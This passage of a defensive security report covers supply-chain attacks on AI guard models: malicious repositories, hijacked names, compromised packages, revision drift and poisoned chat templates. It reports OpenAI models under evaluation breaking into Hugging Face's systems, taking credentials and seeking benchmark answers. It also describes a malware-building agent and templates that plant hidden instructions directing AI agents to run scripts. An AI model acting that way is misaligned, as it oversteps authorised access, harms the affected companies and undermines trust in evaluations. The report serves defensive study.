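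The flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains how the library could load code that the check had missed. In one flaw, the loader picked up a file that the check had not considered. In another, which scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, a publisher could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. That attack worked only on a first download, but someone who controlled a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it, and expect some users to have loaded the altered code. A third flaw skipped the check when the model came from a folder on the user's own disk.

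Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran Security, reported the first two flaws on March 19. Hugging Face fixed all the flaws in diffusers 0.38.0, released on May 1, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the public record for the timing flaw, lists every version before 0.38.0 as affected.

Text guards do not normally use diffusers, but many use transformers. Zafran said it had found a similar flaw in transformers and that Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it. Mascellino's article of July 28, 2026 gives no details of that flaw and mentions no fix. The diffusers case is reason enough not to rely on `trust_remote_code` as the only barrier between an unknown repository and a machine that holds passwords.

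### A credential stealer from November 2026

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, with a program for stealing credentials in its files. JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

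The repository had several ways to run the same program. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, two pickle files contained copies of the program, and the chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which transformers processes templates. Current default settings would have stopped all of them. The Python code runs only if `trust_remote_code` is enabled, PyTorch 2.6 and later don't load the pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template. The template would have worked in some other server programs, which process templates without that restriction.

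Once running, the program collected environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and keys, and any token that would let it act within Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The program first stole from the agent's own machine, when a test run published the agent's API key and database password fourteen seconds after the upload.

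Five hours later the same account, under a new name, released a second model. It contained only code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code looked for files and settings typical of servers that run models for other people, and a company might run its guard on such a server. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

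### Loading a guard with less risk

The simplest defence is to load only safetensors files and set the loading library to refuse anything else. If a guard is available only as a pickle file, the operator can load it once, save the weights as safetensors, and use only the new file from then on. The first load runs any code the pickle contains, so it belongs on a disposable machine with nothing worth stealing. PyTorch's restricted mode is worth using there too, because malware running during the conversion could alter the weights as they are saved. Conversion does not fix weights that were already compromised.

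Operators of most guards lose nothing by refusing remote code. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires it, and the Gen variant, which does not, cannot stop a reply halfway through. An operator who wants Stream can read the code, keep a copy of the version they read, and load only that copy. The number of files to read is small on average. Across the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, about 46,000 repositories contained 67,009 Python files that could run on loading, or roughly three files for every two repositories. A reviewer could still miss malicious code that an attacker had carefully hidden.

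The remaining defence, in case the others fail, is to load and run the guard in an isolated process with no credentials and no network access except its connection to the application. This is practical because a guard can work without credentials, unlike an agent that sends emails or edits databases. A separate program can download the guard's files beforehand and copy them across.

The November stealer would have found little to take from such a process and no way to send it out. But a rule that blocked all internet traffic except to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data through, because the program sent it there. ThreatRoundup advises operators whose servers must download from the hub to block uploads to it.

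Malicious code inside the guard's process can overwrite its verdicts without a password or an internet connection, so isolation does not protect them. Even a well-isolated guard therefore has to come from a publisher the operator has good reason to trust.

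## Impersonated and hijacked repositories

An operator choosing a guard on a model hub mostly goes by the repository's name, its description and its apparent number of users. An attacker can make these misleading in four ways. The simplest is a lookalike name, where the attacker opens a new account and publishes something that resembles a well-known model. With a reused name, the attacker registers the exact name of an account that the original publisher has deleted. In an account takeover, the attacker steals a password or access token and publishes through the genuine account. In a breach of the hub, the attacker breaks into the company that stores everyone's files.

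| Attack | Check that it defeats | Check that can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Recognising the model's name and reading its description | Comparing the account name with a link on the publisher's own website |
| Reused name | Comparing the full address with older documentation | Requesting a revision that the operator has already examined |
| Account takeover | Confirming that the account belongs to the publisher | Comparing the files with hashes from before the takeover |
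| Breach of the hub | Reading the hashes, histories and scan results that the hub displays | Comparing the files with hashes or copies kept somewhere else |

Comparing hashes works against all four attacks, but only if the operator has the hash of a good copy. Someone downloading a guard for the first time won't have that hash unless the publisher posts it outside the hub.

### The fake Privacy Filter

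On May 7, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy from an unrelated account, Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The attacker's one change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

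The script first printed fake training output from a dummy model to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public web page and ran it, hidden from the user. On Windows, the command installed a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other servers, and sent them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

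The attack compromised host machines. HiddenLayer's analysis describes credential theft but reports no change to how Privacy Filter detects personal data.

The defences against pickle files and remote code would not have helped a user who followed the instructions, because that user started the script by hand. Pinning a revision would not have helped either, because the command came from a web page outside the repository and the attacker could switch to different malware without changing any file on Hugging Face. Downloading the files was not enough to cause an infection, and HiddenLayer's warning is for people who ran something from the repository on a Windows machine.

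The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Llama Guard 4 had less than a third as many downloads in a month. HiddenLayer judged that the fake's figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", and its evidence is strongest for the likes. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the fake had names that fitted one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits.

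HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so we don't know how many were by real people or how many people ran the script. Some were probably genuine, since anyone browsing the trending list would have seen the fake at the top. After HiddenLayer reported the repository, Hugging Face confirmed that it broke the hub's terms of service and removed it.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a second account, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on April 24. The repository names borrowed from popular chat models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This suggests that the attacker was imitating whatever releases people were searching for, and that Privacy Filter's role as a safeguard had little to do with the choice. A newly released guard is still a good target for impersonation, because many people want it and few of them know which repository is official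 yet.

### Substituted Qwen2 models

Pluto Security found a larger set of fakes in autumn 2026, according to the Russian news article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but ran a crypto farm"; Antipov, 2026). The campaign began in September and used 31 repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, an older language model from Alibaba, and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's program ran before any model loaded, without needing a software flaw.

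The most downloaded repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's server and disguised the miner as part of Linux. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. By October 28, qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads.

Pluto warned that a download does not always mean an infection, but other evidence shows that the malware reached real machines. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Pluto also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

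Hugging Face's automatic scans did not catch the fakes. Antipov writes that the scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face and ModelScope took down the accounts behind the first wave, but the attacker put up another 19 repositories within days. When Antipov's article came out on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

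These fakes imitated a general-purpose model, but the same trick would work with a guard model. Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from the same developer as Qwen2 and requires `trust_remote_code`, so users who have to enable that option for the real model might also enable it for a fake. Checking the account name, MENXIANGYU, would have shown that qwen2-tiny was a fake.

One later variant could escape a container and take over the host server. Anyone testing code from an unknown publisher therefore needs a separate machine, because a container on a shared server may not isolate it.

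### Names that someone else can register

Checking the account name fails when the name is correct but now belongs to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. The new owner could then create a repository at the old address, and software that loaded the model by name would fetch the new owner's files.

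Suppose a small company publishes a guard and later deletes its account. Operators whose software tries to download the guard then get an error. This gives them some warning, but if an attacker quickly recreates the repository at the same address, the error may look like a temporary fault.

The change is much harder to notice after a transfer. Suppose a larger company buys the small one and moves the guard to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so operators can leave the old name in their code for years. If the buyer then deletes the old account, an attacker can register it and publish a guard under the old name. Hugging Face then serves the attacker's repository instead of redirecting the request. The operators' software never stops working, so they have no reason to check.

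Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. In Google's Vertex AI, they found models whose publishers no longer had accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. Deploying it through Vertex AI gave them access to the container running the model, which had only limited access within Google's cloud. In the same test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they obtained the permissions of the deployed service, an initial point of entry into a customer's cloud environment. They removed the code after the demonstrations.

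They also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to model names anyone could register. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several vulnerable models. A customer of such a catalogue could receive an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

These were demonstrations by researchers, and Saraf and Balassiano report no criminal use of the method. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. But Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

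Both cloud tests ended in access to a machine, but an attacker could just as well use the old address to publish a guard model retrained to let certain harmful text through.

Operators can also depend on a name they never typed, because an adapter's configuration usually gives the address of its base model. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, and they recommend searching code for every model reference. For important systems, they advise keeping a scanned copy of the model in storage that the operator controls. They also recommend pinning each model to a specific revision. If the repository now holds only an attacker's files, a request for the original revision will normally return an error instead of a silent replacement.

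### Stolen accounts

In an account takeover, the repository's address, history and reputation are genuine. The attacker only needs a credential the hub accepts, such as a password, a session cookie or an access token with permission to change files.

The malware in the fake Privacy Filter collected credentials of this kind. HiddenLayer warned victims that a stolen session cookie can get an attacker past multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that many companies use so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. If an employee of a guard's publisher had run the script, the attacker might have been able to change the real guard. HiddenLayer reports nothing like this, but an attacker who compromised a computer at the publisher could plausibly alter the guard's verdicts at every company that uses it.

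The publisher is best placed to notice a takeover, because its staff know which changes they made. An outside operator sees what looks like an ordinary update from the right account. Publishers can reduce the risk by letting only a few people change a released guard and watching for revisions that nobody on the team recognises.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). It also said it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It had not yet established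 whether the intruder had reached customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

OpenAI has confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it was evaluating for hacking ability at the time.

The company's post-mortem, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, goes through its findings and the later corrections. The intrusion had reached further than the first notice indicated:

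- The intruder accessed five customer datasets, an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories.
- It read a stored secret that contained 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on the places where the company keeps credentials and keys.
- It obtained write permissions.

Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had gone out to users. It also found no sign that anyone had written to its database from the machines it examined.

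The company then corrected the post-mortem several times. It clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. It had first said that the five customer datasets contained answers to a benchmark, and changed this to say that they appeared to be connected with benchmark problems. It also clarified that Modal, a cloud company whose customer's service the intruder had used, had not itself been breached, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. None of the corrections Dubach lists withdraws the finding about public models.

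The finding about public models is weaker than the one about packages and container images. Hugging Face said it had verified the packages and images, but for public models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Investigators could have missed tampering if the logs were incomplete or altered by the intruder, or if they had no reliable earlier copy to compare with a suspicious file.

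Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder altered a public model. If the investigation would have caught four out of five such changes, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would have caught only one in five, the chance is still about 8%.

In this case, 10% is probably too high a starting point. The intruder was looking for solutions to a test, and changing somebody's guard would not have helped it find them. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the intruder made all its destructive requests to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. The public models are therefore probably intact. An intruder who wanted to weaken a popular guard would have had a strong reason to hide the change, and the same statement from Hugging Face would then be much less reassuring.

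An operator who recorded the hashes of their guard's files before July 9, when the campaign began, can get stronger evidence by downloading the files again and calculating the hashes on their own machine. Matching hashes show that those files have not changed, whatever the hub's logs contain. Operators who first downloaded the guard during or after the intrusion have no earlier hashes, so they would need the publisher's original files, or an older copy from someone they trust, to compare against.

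### Downloads, likes and badges

A download counter records requests for files. One person with a script can make thousands of requests, and so can a company whose servers fetch the same model every time they restart. A high count also does not show that the files work. A "Qwen2" repository with no model in it received more than 28,000 downloads.

Likes are slightly harder to fake because each one needs an account, but the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter apparently had hundreds. A user who looked through the accounts might have noticed the pattern in their names, though the next attacker can easily choose more varied ones. Fake activity can also push a repository onto the trending list, where real users find it.

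Repositories with few downloads can also be malicious. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) found five malicious models in a scan of 3.27 million repositories. Together, the five had only 2,428 downloads.

A guard model's popularity, if real, is better evidence that it contains no malware than that its verdicts are sound. If thousands of companies have run a model for a year, there is a fair chance that one of them would have noticed a password stealer in it. They are much less likely to notice that it passes slightly more harmful text than it should, since missed detections rarely draw complaints. In both cases, the evidence applies only to the versions that people have already used. An attacker who takes over a popular account keeps its download count and can publish a new version that nobody has tested.

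Vertex AI marked some Hugging Face models with a verified badge, a green tick which meant that Google had confirmed the model could run on its service. A customer could easily have read the tick as confirming who made the model or that it was safe. Saraf and Balassiano found it on models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. Google's daily scans now remove the tick in such cases.

A badge that confirms which company controls an account is more useful because it would expose most lookalikes. Open-OSS, for example, could not have shown that it was OpenAI. But a stolen account would normally keep its badge, and so would every account on a breached hub.

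For a first download, a link on the publisher's own website is better evidence than any of these figures. A user who started from OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter would have reached OpenAI's account, whatever topped the trending list. Old links are less reliable, because the publisher may have since moved the model and given up the account. If the oldest revision in the repository is newer than the page that links to it, someone may have re-registered the account name, and the operator should ask the publisher before loading anything.

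## Compromised packages around the guard

A guard model can have the same weights its publisher released and still fail, because it depends on the framework that calls it and the inference library that runs it. Some deployments also have a gateway, a server that passes requests between applications and models and can block or forward a message based on the guard's verdict. These are usually separate packages, and each one installs further packages that the operator may not know about.

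An attacker who alters any of this software can change the guard's verdict or how the application acts on it. For example, reversing how Mozilla.ai's library reads Granite Guardian's "yes" and "no" would let harmful text through. An altered inference library could return "safe" without running the model, and an altered gateway could record "unsafe" and forward the message anyway. In all these cases, the weights would still match the publisher's hash. Testing the model on its own would also miss a change in the framework or gateway, so operators need to send some test items through the whole application.

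These packages can also expose the host. Unlike the guard model itself, a framework or gateway often needs a key for the main model and a connection to it. The attackers in the incidents below sought this kind of credential.

### The guardrails-ai release of May 11, 2026

The company Guardrails AI publishes guardrails-ai, a Python framework that adds safety checks to applications built on language models. On May 11, 2026, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where most Python users get their packages.

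The attacker got in with an employee's stolen GitHub access token, which lets a program act on the employee's behalf. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which draws on the maintainers' advisory, the attacker used the token to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. This exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish the package.

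SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), written as the attack unfolded, found that the attacker had not triggered the project's normal release workflow. The two accounts are compatible if the attacker got the secrets through other workflows and then uploaded the package directly.

SafeDep, a software security company, compared the malicious version with 0.10.0 and found that the only change was 15 extra lines in one file. On Linux, those lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it whenever an application imported the package. Installing the package did not trigger them, so a test installation in an isolated environment would have looked normal. As with the fake Privacy Filter, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the published files.

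Security researchers identified the release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the whole project. The quarantine also blocked the clean versions, so the maintainers told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub. They later released a clean version, 0.10.2. *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), the incident's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists that version as safe.

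Downgrading was not enough for anyone who had installed 0.10.1, because it would not secure stolen passwords or remove a program that was already running. The maintainers' notice, GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), advised these users to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential accessible from it. It also told them to check their GitHub accounts for workflows and repositories they had not authorised. The company cancelled all API keys for its Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe services on May 13.

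### What the maintainers could and could not see

The Guardrails AI maintainers reported that their infrastructure had received no requests from the malicious version. They also found no evidence in their logs that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This is reassuring about their servers, but it is weak evidence that users' machines were safe, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's server instead.

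According to the description Google's security team supplied for OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), the package steals credentials, spreads to every package it can access and tries to remain on the user's machine. SafeDep could not recover the second program before the attacker's server became unavailable, so its analysis stops at the download.

A user who imported the package on Linux that evening therefore has good reason to assume that the attacker took their credentials. Someone who ran it only on Windows or macOS would not have triggered the download. None of these accounts names a victim of the guardrails-ai release or reports that a verdict changed. The 15 lines did not change the framework's checking code, although the program they downloaded could have.

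### The wider campaign

The attack on guardrails-ai was a small part of a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud and attribute to the group TeamPCP. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 packages, almost all of them on npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. The only other Python package it found was mistralai, the official library of Mistral AI, which released the Shieldstral guard three months later. The malicious guardrails-ai release used a web domain that also appeared in the npm malware, and the domain displayed a message signed "TeamPCP".

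Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm that stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems (the servers that test and package software), then used them to infect other projects. The attackers probably chose guardrails-ai because they could get into it and its users had credentials worth stealing. The package's role as a safeguard may not have mattered to them.

The affected packages had more than 518 million downloads in total, according to OX Security figures reported by The Hacker News (2026). This total reflects the packages' popularity and doesn't measure how many machines the malware reached. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) also reports confirmed harm at OpenAI, where the campaign affected two employees and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees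 could access.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

TeamPCP's name had appeared in the LiteLLM attack seven weeks earlier. LiteLLM can run as a library or a gateway. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities.

In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's GitHub project. The Trivy team discovered the theft and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The maintainers explain in GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

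On March 19, the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, and changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag is a label, such as "0.34.2", that points to a specific version of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it to another. Build systems that had used the same tag for months now received the attacker's code. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, explains that the code stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

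LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses that let the attacker go further. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although a scanner does not need them.

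On March 24, the attacker published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8. Both versions had a credential stealer in the gateway's main server file, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A gateway that enforces a guard's verdicts would do so through the same server, so an attacker with different aims could have disabled the guard there.

The link to Trivy is well supported. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM release to a token exposed through Trivy, and a separate investigation in Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also connects the two attacks. LiteLLM's executives are slightly more cautious and describe the link as their current understanding.

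Published figures for how long the malicious versions were available range from LiteLLM's 40 minutes to Kaspersky's just over five hours. PyPI, which runs the index and can see its own records, puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes, which is the best guide to how long users could install them. Kaspersky's figure roughly matches the time until the files were completely removed, by 16:00 UTC.

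In that time, users and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, so PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. As with model downloads, the number of affected organisations was probably much smaller than the download count. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its dependencies.

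A guard operator could make the same mistake with a scanner for pickle files. The scanner needs to read the model but doesn't need the operator's cloud or publishing credentials, so it can run in an environment without them. LiteLLM is now separating its tests, security scans and releases this way.

### Measures that would have helped

A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every package an application installs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. A "cooldown" makes the installer ignore releases newer than a chosen age, such as three days. Users can adopt both themselves.

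The package's developers can use short-lived publishing credentials. Their build system authenticates to PyPI at each release and receives a token that soon expires, so they don't need to keep a permanent token in the system. PyPI calls this Trusted Publishers.

| Incident | Existing lockfile with hashes | Three-day waiting period | Short-lived credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | Would have protected users | Would have protected users | Might have stopped the release |
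| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Would have protected users | Would have protected users | Would probably have stopped the release |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Would have protected users who pinned an earlier release | Would have protected users | Might have cut off the attacker after the February theft |
| Trivy's changed tags | Pinning by commit hash would have helped if it covered every component | Might not have helped | Might have cut off the attacker after the February theft |

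#### Lockfiles

The malicious guardrails-ai and LiteLLM releases had new version numbers, so pinning an existing version would have been enough to avoid them. Hashes matter when an attacker changes what an existing name refers to, as happened with Trivy's tags. A user who had pinned trivy-action to "0.34.2" would have received the malicious code, unlike one who had pinned a recent commit hash. The same problem can arise with a guard model's weights if an operator identifies them only by repository name.

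Pinning also has to cover indirect dependencies. Before April 9, 2025, trivy-action loaded another component, setup-trivy, by a tag that someone could change. Users who had pinned an earlier trivy-action commit got the correct version, which could then fetch a malicious setup-trivy.

Guardrails-ai has a similar extra layer, because users can add checks from the company's Guardrails Hub. OSV (2026) records a flaw that let a malicious package on the Hub run a script on the user's machine during installation. This was a vulnerability, not a known attack. A lockfile for the operator's Python packages might not cover such a script.

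A lockfile does not protect a user who creates or updates it while a malicious release is available. The file will contain the malicious version's hash, and later installations will accept that version as correct.

#### Waiting periods

PyPI quarantined the malicious guardrails-ai and LiteLLM releases within about three hours, and Trivy's maintainers removed version 0.69.4 in about the same time. Waiting three days before installing a new release would have been more than enough to avoid all three. Waiting works because other people examine a release before the operator installs it. Automated scanners do some of this checking, but users also sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and there might be fewer such reports if everyone waited.

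A waiting period would be much less useful against an update that tampers with how verdicts are handled. Researchers can spot malware when it contacts an unfamiliar server. A framework update that quietly ignores one category of "unsafe" verdicts might do nothing else suspicious, and three days could easily pass before anyone noticed.

Waiting also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that automate package updates, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Operators who use a different tool may have to set up this exception themselves.

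A waiting period might have failed for another reason with Trivy's changed tags. The attacker copied the original commits' dates and authors, so a tool that relied on those dates could have mistaken new malicious code for a release from years earlier.

#### Publishing credentials

Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the malicious LiteLLM release. The last known malicious Trivy files were gone by about 01:40 UTC on March 23, about 33 hours before the first malicious LiteLLM version appeared. If the attacker stole the publishing token while those files were available, a short-lived token would have expired before the release.

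They offer less protection against an attacker who is inside the build system during a release. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how attackers in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign extracted tokens from a running build of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers then published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, so the tokens' short lifetime made little difference.

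It is less clear whether Trusted Publishers would have prevented the guardrails-ai attack. The company would not have needed a permanent PyPI token, so the attacker could not have stolen one. But the attacker could already use the employee's GitHub token to start workflows, and might have been able to make one of them publish the release. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release, which would have given Guardrails AI another chance to stop the attack, unless the employee's token also let the attacker approve the release.

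## Revision drift and pinning

A lockfile usually leaves out a guard's model files, which the software downloads separately from a hub. If the code gives only the repository's name, as Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4 does, the library downloads whatever is on the default branch at that moment. According to Checkmarx's entry on a flaw in diffusers, *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, two such requests in a row can return different revisions without warning.

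Revision drift is a change in the files a deployment loads under an unchanged name. It often takes effect when a server starts. Suppose a retailer runs its guard on ten servers and the publisher updates the guard's repository. The running servers keep the old files in memory. If the retailer then adds two servers to handle more traffic, those two load the new revision, and the same message can pass on one server and fail on another. Nobody at the retailer changed the guard, so the cause doesn't appear in the retailer's own records.

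### Harmless and hostile drift

Publishers change their files often, usually for good reasons. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined the histories of 52,227 models and found changes to the weight files in about a third of them, with an average of roughly 12 changes each. Some of these changes probably only added the same weights in another format, so the models' behaviour probably changed less often. Many publishers also put each new release in its own repository, as IBM did with granite-guardian-3.1-2b. An operator who loads such a repository will mostly receive corrections rather than a new generation of the guard.

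Even a correction can change a guard's verdicts. A retrained guard may give higher or lower scores, so the operator's old threshold no longer fits. A corrected chat template changes the text around every item the guard reads. A new label order can do the most damage. Some guards return a list of scores, and a configuration file specifies which position means "safe" and which "unsafe". If the publisher swaps the two but the operator's application always reads the first score as "safe", it will pass harmful items and block harmless ones.

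Hostile drift, whether from a malicious publisher or a stolen account, reaches the operator as a new revision under the old name, just as a correction does. The loading library can't distinguish the two, so an operator who wants protection from either has to block new revisions from loading until someone has checked them.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retailer has set its guard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages. The publisher then retrains the guard, and the new version gives slightly higher scores overall. More harmless messages now exceed the threshold, so the false positive rate rises to 3% and the guard wrongly blocks three times as many messages. The retailer would probably hear about this from its customers.

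An update that lowers the scores is more dangerous. Suppose a month's traffic contains a million harmless messages and 10,000 harmful ones. The update raises the false negative rate from 20% to 35%, so the guard misses 3,500 harmful messages instead of 2,000. It also lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, so the guard wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless messages instead of 10,000. Total blocks fall from 18,000 to 11,500, and customers complain less. The retailer could easily conclude that the guard had become more accurate.

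In both cases, the retailer could probably undo much of the damage by setting the threshold again on labelled examples, but it has no reason to do that unless it knows the guard has changed.

### Poisoned chat templates

An attacker can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, because a malicious chat template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025), written for the company Pillar Security, warns of this attack in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, settings and template into one file. People often use GGUF to run compressed models on their own computers.

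Fogel demonstrated the problem on a small Microsoft model and also found that Hugging Face's page showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. A careful user could therefore read a clean template and then download a different file with a malicious one. Hugging Face replied that this was an interface display issue rather than a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models, replied that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download.

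*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then measured the effect on 18 models from seven families. The researchers tested each model with its original template and with an altered one, and with and without a trigger in the input. When the template was altered and the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. Results were similar in four inference programs, and the altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

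The attack was less reliable against AI agents. On one benchmark, it made agents carry out the attacker's task in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

Fogel and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, the general-purpose model that OpenAI adapted into the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 4%. They did not test any guard models, but this result makes it unlikely that guards are immune. A model trained only to classify text might still follow stray instructions less readily than a chat model.

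Unlike altered weights, an altered template is readable. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can find the added logic, and that the real problem is people not yet treating templates as code. The change is easy to overlook, because it added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. Comparing a template with the original publisher's version is more reliable than just reading it, and should often be practical, because the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

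A difference from the original does not prove an attack, since a template can also be changed to make a model safer. Pillar Security also tested a template designed to resist manipulation and found that, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, it improved models' refusal of jailbreak attempts by an average of 12.5%.

### Malspark's scan of November 2026

Sixteen months after Fogel's warning, poisoned templates turned up in real attacks. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face as part of a project called Malspark. Of these, 226,310 were GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). It found five malicious models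 from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day.

An account named Mir2k published two of the five, on November 22 and 24. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, where the software for running models never reads. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control of the computer, but loading the model did not start it.

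Both models had clean templates at first. On November 26, the attacker replaced the templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates included an instruction to begin every reply with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

What a user received therefore depended on the download date. Someone who downloaded a Mir2k model on November 25 got the malware without the instruction that led to it, while anyone using the same address on November 27 got both. The two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, but the published figures do not separate earlier downloads from later ones.

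The other account, timdedid, published three identical models with 482 downloads between them. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added an instruction for any AI agent with access to system commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

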